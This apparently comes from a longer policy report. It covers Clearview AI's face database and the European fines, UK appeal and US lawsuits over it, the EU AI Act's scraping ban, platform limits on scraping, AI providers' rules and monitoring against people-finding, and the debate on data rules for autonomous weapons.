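Clearview AI uses crawlers, programs that search the public web for pictures of faces. The British ruling in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (Williams, Church and Butler, 2025) describes how the company copies each picture with some related data, and how its software converts the face into a set of numbers called a facial vector. When a customer uploads a photograph, the software looks for stored faces with similar vectors and reports the matches.

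Clearview's pictures came from social media, news sites, the payment app Venmo and other public pages, according to the National Law Review. Each match links to the page where Clearview found the picture. A search can therefore reveal a person's friends, politics or religion as well as their name, as the US appeals judge David Hamilton (2026) noted in *In re Clearview AI*.

Clearview's early customers included private companies that wanted to identify people in surveillance footage. The Austrian privacy group noyb says Walmart and Bank of America used Clearview. Plaintiffs in the American case alleged that the company also gave access to political allies, including members of Congress. The New York Times exposed Clearview in January 2020, and regulators and lawyers in several countries soon took action.

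### Fines that Clearview ignored

European regulators found that Clearview had broken the GDPR by collecting people's faces without a legal basis. They fined it and ordered it to stop.

| Country | Year | Fine | Did Clearview challenge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | No |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | No |
| France | 2022 and 2023 | €25.2 million, of which €5.2 million was for ignoring the first order | No |
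| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million | No |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.55 million | Yes |

The four EU countries' fines add up to €95.7 million. According to noyb, Clearview has ignored them, and the regulators have found no way to enforce them. JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024) explains that the Dutch fine is final because the company never objected to it. Clearview says EU privacy law doesn't apply to it, according to Fortune (2024). The regulators can't easily collect in the United States, because American courts generally won't enforce another government's fines.

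The fines did not stop the database from growing. Clearview claimed on its website to have more than 50 billion pictures at the time of the Dutch fine in September 2024. A year later it claimed more than 60 billion, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Clearview advertises these numbers and may exaggerate them, but it is not shrinking its collection to satisfy European regulators.

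In October 2025, noyb asked Austrian prosecutors to investigate Clearview and its managers. Austria's regulator had found the company's conduct illegal in 2023 but only ordered it to delete one complainant's data, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*. Austrian law makes some privacy violations a crime, so a conviction could mean prison for an executive who travels to Europe. That would be harder to ignore than a fine, since Clearview has no European assets. But prosecutors may decline to act on the complaint.

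### The British appeal

Britain is the only European country where Clearview has fought its fine in court. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), first proposed a penalty of just over £17 million. In May 2022 it fined the company £7,552,800 and ordered it to delete British residents' data, according to *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*, a timeline by Privacy International, a campaign group that intervened in the case. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose work it considered outside the reach of British data protection law.

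In October 2025, a higher tribunal overturned that decision. The GDPR covers a foreign company if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Europe, and the British version has the same rule for people in Britain. The tribunal held that automatically collecting, sorting and storing data that someone may later use to profile a person can count as monitoring, even if nobody is actively watching. It also held that the law covers a company whose work relates to monitoring by its customers. It sent the case back to the first tribunal to decide whether the fine was justified.

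Clearview then appealed to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and does not appear to have ruled yet. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, explains that the company disputes both findings. Clearview also argues that serving foreign governments takes its work outside the law. Privacy International replied that only governments can claim that kind of protection, so a private contractor can't claim it through its customers.

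Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview has also argued that an order to delete data could end its business. That may be true, because a photograph doesn't show where its subject lives. A company that must remove every British resident's data might have to guess who lives in Britain, or delete far more than the order requires.

If the ICO wins, it will still have to collect the money and enforce the order in the United States. The ruling would matter more for companies with British offices that might want to build a similar database. It would do little to stop a foreign army or police force from searching the existing one.

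### The Illinois biometric law

Clearview has taken more notice of an Illinois law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires companies to get consent before they collect fingerprints, voiceprints or face scans. People can sue without waiting for a regulator, and can claim $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one.

A trial court accepted an estimate that Clearview was worth about $225 million in January 2024. Successful claims by 225,000 people at $1,000 each would have consumed all of that, and more than 12 million people live in Illinois. Illinois reduced this potential liability in 2024 by limiting each person to one payment, instead of allowing a claim for every scan. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied that limit to older cases too, as reported in Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024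 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under the Illinois law and settled in May 2022. Clearview accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database unless it complied with the Illinois law. It also agreed not to do business in Illinois for five years, even with the police, and to let the state's residents block their faces from search results. Hamilton wrote that Clearview has since served only government agencies and their contractors.

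The Clearview settlement is the best evidence that a law has changed who can use a large face database. A department store's security guard can no longer use Clearview to identify a customer. Intelligence agencies can still use it, and a police officer can still use it to find a former girlfriend unless the police force checks its officers' searches.

### A settlement that made victims shareholders

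A separate class action covered everyone in the United States whose face was in the database. Clearview couldn't afford a large payment, so the lawyers agreed on the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company, a share then worth roughly $52 million. The class would receive the money if Clearview went public or was sold. Otherwise, a court-appointed official could demand 17% of the revenue the company had earned since the court approved the deal. Clearview accepted no new limits on its business.

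None of the eight people who originally represented the class agreed to the settlement, so the lead lawyers replaced them. A bipartisan group of states also objected. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that they wanted an order to stop Clearview from using class members' faces, or at least a nationwide right to opt out. Other critics pointed out that the people in the database would get more money if Clearview sold more searches.

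A federal appeals court threw out the settlement on 13 July 2026, but on the narrower ground that nobody had represented the people who would receive the least. Illinois residents would have received ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. The court said a settlement of this kind didn't need to restrict Clearview's business, because the plaintiffs might well have lost at trial or bankrupted the company before it paid them anything.

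A face-search firm's bankruptcy might not have protected the people in its database either. When the DNA-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' genetic data was among the assets for sale. Unless a court orders the pictures deleted, a company that buys a bankrupt face-search firm could get them and resume selling searches to private customers.

Hamilton also observed that the objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violate. Outside Illinois, most Americans have little legal protection against someone who copies their public photographs and turns them into facial vectors. Clearview has extended its opt-out to some other states, including California and Virginia, after they passed privacy laws. New York's Senate approved a biometric privacy bill in June 2026.

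### The EU ban on scraping faces

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned companies from selling or using AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of pictures from the internet or security cameras. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban has no exception for consent, so companies cannot avoid it by using consent pop-ups.

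The ban covers only "untargeted" scraping, meaning the collection of as many faces as possible, so it may not apply to a system that looks for pictures of one named person or of a list of people chosen in advance. Such a search could be just as dangerous when the aim is to attack particular people. Privacy law still applies to it, but is less simple than the ban. The ban also doesn't cover voices, or collections of faces that developers use only to train image generators. The whole Act exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

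The GDPR can apply to a foreign company that monitors people in Europe, while the AI Act mainly applies when a company offers its system in the EU or someone uses the results there. A company that scrapes Europeans' faces but sells searches only to American agencies could therefore argue that the Act's ban does not cover it.

The ban had been in force for more than a year when *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* (Koever, 2026) reported that a well-known face-search site, which Europeans can open in a browser, was still operating as before. Germany's Federal Network Agency, which is responsible for enforcing the ban there, said little about the site. The article also accuses the German government of manoeuvring around the ban. The ban may have discouraged other companies from starting similar sites, but it has not removed the site that was its most obvious target.

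### Public face-search sites and copied databases

Public face-search sites matter more to lone attackers than Clearview does, because users don't need to work for the police or have a government contract. A stalker who has photographed a stranger lacks only a name. The settlement that removed Clearview's private customers doesn't affect these sites.

The operator of a face search site could limit people to searching for their own faces by requiring a live picture that matches the uploaded one. This would stop most stalkers who now get a name from a snapshot, though no published study has measured how much it would reduce misuse. It would also prevent journalists from using the site to identify a soldier in a war crimes video, and the operator would collect more faces.

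Opting out is awkward for a similar reason. To block someone's face from its results, the company needs a picture of it and has to keep the vector, or its crawlers will add the person again when they next find a photograph. California's deletion platform scrambles email addresses, but that method wouldn't work for faces because it only matches identical inputs, and two photographs of one face produce slightly different vectors.

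No regulator can reliably recall a face database once others have copied it. An order binds only the companies it names, and people can't change their faces the way they can reset an advertising ID. When the FTC acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition in 2023, it ordered the company to delete its images and the software developed from them, and to have outside recipients delete their copies. The requirement for outside recipients works if the company kept a record of who they were, but not if someone stole the data.

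Even complete deletion of face templates may be temporary. Facebook deleted the templates of more than a billion people in 2021 but kept the photographs. Three years later its owner, Meta, began testing face recognition again to catch fraudulent adverts. As long as the original pictures remain online, another company can build a new database. Preventing the first collection therefore does more good than ordering deletion later.

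### What platforms and courts can do about scraping

Websites can make bulk copying harder by limiting how fast visitors load pages, requiring them to log in, and hiding details such as lists of friends. They can also threaten to sue. In 2020, Google, Facebook, Twitter and others told Clearview to stop copying their pages, but its database kept growing.

US courts have given websites only limited help against scraping. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a federal appeals court held in 2022 that copying public profiles probably did not violate the main US law against hacking. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, so LinkedIn could still win on contract law. In 2024, another court ruled that Meta's terms did not stop the data company Bright Data from copying public pages while logged out. A website has a stronger case when visitors must accept its terms to see the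 page.

European law also requires websites to protect their users' data from scrapers. Scrapers used Facebook's feature for finding friends to collect the phone numbers and other details of about 533 million users, and someone published the data in 2021. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €265 million for designing the feature without enough protection. Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin, which makes it much easier to fine than an unknown scraper. The fine gave other platforms a reason to fix similar features, but it couldn't make the published phone numbers private again.

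Limits on copying mostly hinder attackers who need many people's data, such as a government that wants data on every critic in a city. They barely affect someone who reads one woman's profile every evening. There is little evidence that these limits work, because platforms publish how many accounts they block but not how much data scrapers still get.

Strong rules against scraping would also stop useful work, and a platform with the power to stop all copying can use it against critics and justify this as privacy protection. In 2021 Facebook, citing privacy, shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political adverts with volunteers' help. X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate for collecting posts to study hate speech. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its criticism.

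The EU has tried to separate the two by giving qualified researchers a right to access public data from very large platforms. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. The right helps academics more than reporters, who may not qualify and may not want to tell a company what they are investigating.

A rule like Illinois's avoids much of this conflict because it restricts turning faces into searchable vectors. A reporter can still save a politician's deleted post, and a researcher can still count adverts, because neither task requires a face database. The rule does less to limit the use of scraped text, which a language model can search without biometric data.

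### AI providers' rules on finding people

The leading American AI companies forbid much of what an attacker would want from an assistant. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies ban building face recognition databases without consent. They also ban profiling people or inferring sensitive traits about them. Anthropic's September 2025 policy forbids tracking someone's physical location without consent, and Google's rules forbid tracking or monitoring people without consent. The companies revise these policies often and can grant exceptions to particular customers.

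Companies enforce these rules partly through the model, which may refuse a request, and partly through monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic both use software to flag suspicious activity, and their staff investigate and can close accounts. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its reviewers may also alert the police when they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else. Refusals varied widely between models in the experiments on identifying people, so monitoring gives a company a second chance to intervene when a model doesn't refuse.

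This monitoring has caught some users who appeared to work for governments. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. Some of the users had asked for help designing systems to monitor social media. One had tried to find out who funded a critical account on X, and another had wanted to identify the organisers of a petition in Mongolia. OpenAI said its models gave them only public information. These cases show that providers can detect some attempts to profile critics, but not how many they miss, and OpenAI is the only source for them.

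Monitoring is difficult because most people who look for someone have an innocent reason, such as finding a lost relative or delivering court papers. Suppose 10 out of a million such requests are dangerous, and software flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag 9 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so staff who read them all would review about 1,100 harmless requests for each dangerous one. Companies can reduce this work by looking for patterns, such as repeated searches for the same woman combined with threats, but that requires them to keep and connect more of what users type.

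None of this applies to a model that someone has downloaded. The developer may put similar rules in the licence. Meta's Llama licence, for instance, forbids collecting or inferring private information about people without the legal right to do so. But the developer never sees the requests, so it can't notice a violation or close an account. Removing personal data from the training set would still affect every copy.

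An attacker with a downloaded AI model usually still needs a people-search site, a face search or a purchased file to find somebody's current home, and the companies that supply these can check their customers. Controls on data therefore affect some attackers that AI companies can't see. AI companies' rules mainly affect people who choose the most convenient commercial assistant, probably including many stalkers but fewer intelligence agencies.

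Some companies have also loosened their rules on military work. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) notes that Meta opened its models to national security work in 2024 and that Google dropped a promise not to pursue AI for weapons and surveillance in 2025. A voluntary promise can protect people from a company's government customers only while the company keeps it.

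### The case for data rules in a weapons treaty

Privacy International published that briefing in March 2026 to influence UN talks on autonomous weapons. It argues that the talks have focused on human control and the laws of war and neglected the personal data the weapons rely on.

Developers need data to train and test the software that makes a weapon autonomous, and the weapon processes more data when someone uses it. Some of this data comes from civilian life. Ukrainian authorities, for example, have used Clearview to link battlefield photographs to Russian soldiers' social media profiles.

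Ordinary privacy law does little to limit the use of personal data in AI-enabled weapons, because the GDPR, the AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention all have exceptions for national security or defence. Privacy International concludes that this use takes place in "a regulatory vacuum". It also disputes that more data makes weapons more accurate, because large collections contain errors and biases, and more data can simply produce more targets. A person who approves an attack may trust the machine too much or have too little time to correct it.

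The briefing therefore recommends a binding treaty that covers weapons from research to export. States would have to show, under independent oversight, that each use of personal data was lawful, necessary and proportionate, and they could not cite national security to avoid doing so. They would also have to disclose more about the data they use. Armed forces could not reuse civilian data, especially from social media or commercial sources, for targeting without clear legal safeguards.

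That last proposal would address a problem that national privacy laws don't solve, but the briefing overstates how much autonomous weapons depend on personal data. A drone that recognises tanks doesn't need anyone's photograph, and Fishman's attacker could select people by their clothes. Data rules matter most for weapons that look for particular individuals or members of a group.

Many systems that use personal data to select people are not autonomous weapons. The Israeli officers who described Lavender said people approved its targets, so a treaty limited to weapons that attack without human intervention might not cover it. Privacy International tries to close this gap by including "enabling systems" and other military AI in its proposal. That makes the proposal more useful but harder to negotiate, because governments would have to accept rules on their intelligence work as well as their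 weapons.

Checking compliance would be harder still. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from the outside of a drone whether its software was trained on purchased photographs, and an army can change that software overnight. They would need training records that governments regard as secret. A ban on supplying commercial data for targeting might be easier to enforce, since companies keep contracts and payment records that a national regulator can inspect.

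### The Geneva conference

The 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do about autonomous weapons after more than ten years of talks. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

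The United States preferred voluntary rules. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war cover these weapons. Those laws do forbid attacks on civilians, whatever technology an army uses. But they mainly regulate the attack and barely address buying or scraping data years earlier. Supporters of a treaty also argue that the drafters of those laws did not have automated targeting decisions in mind.

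Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the effort for a binding agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one.

As a compromise, a group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Ziegler (2026) took a view closer to the Red Cross's in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The draft could still include rules on personal data, but any country can block them.

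Countries that want a treaty could also negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could include strict data rules without American or Russian consent, but the treaty would not bind either country. It would affect terrorists and militias only indirectly, by making the weapons harder to get, but many already build theirs from commercial drones.
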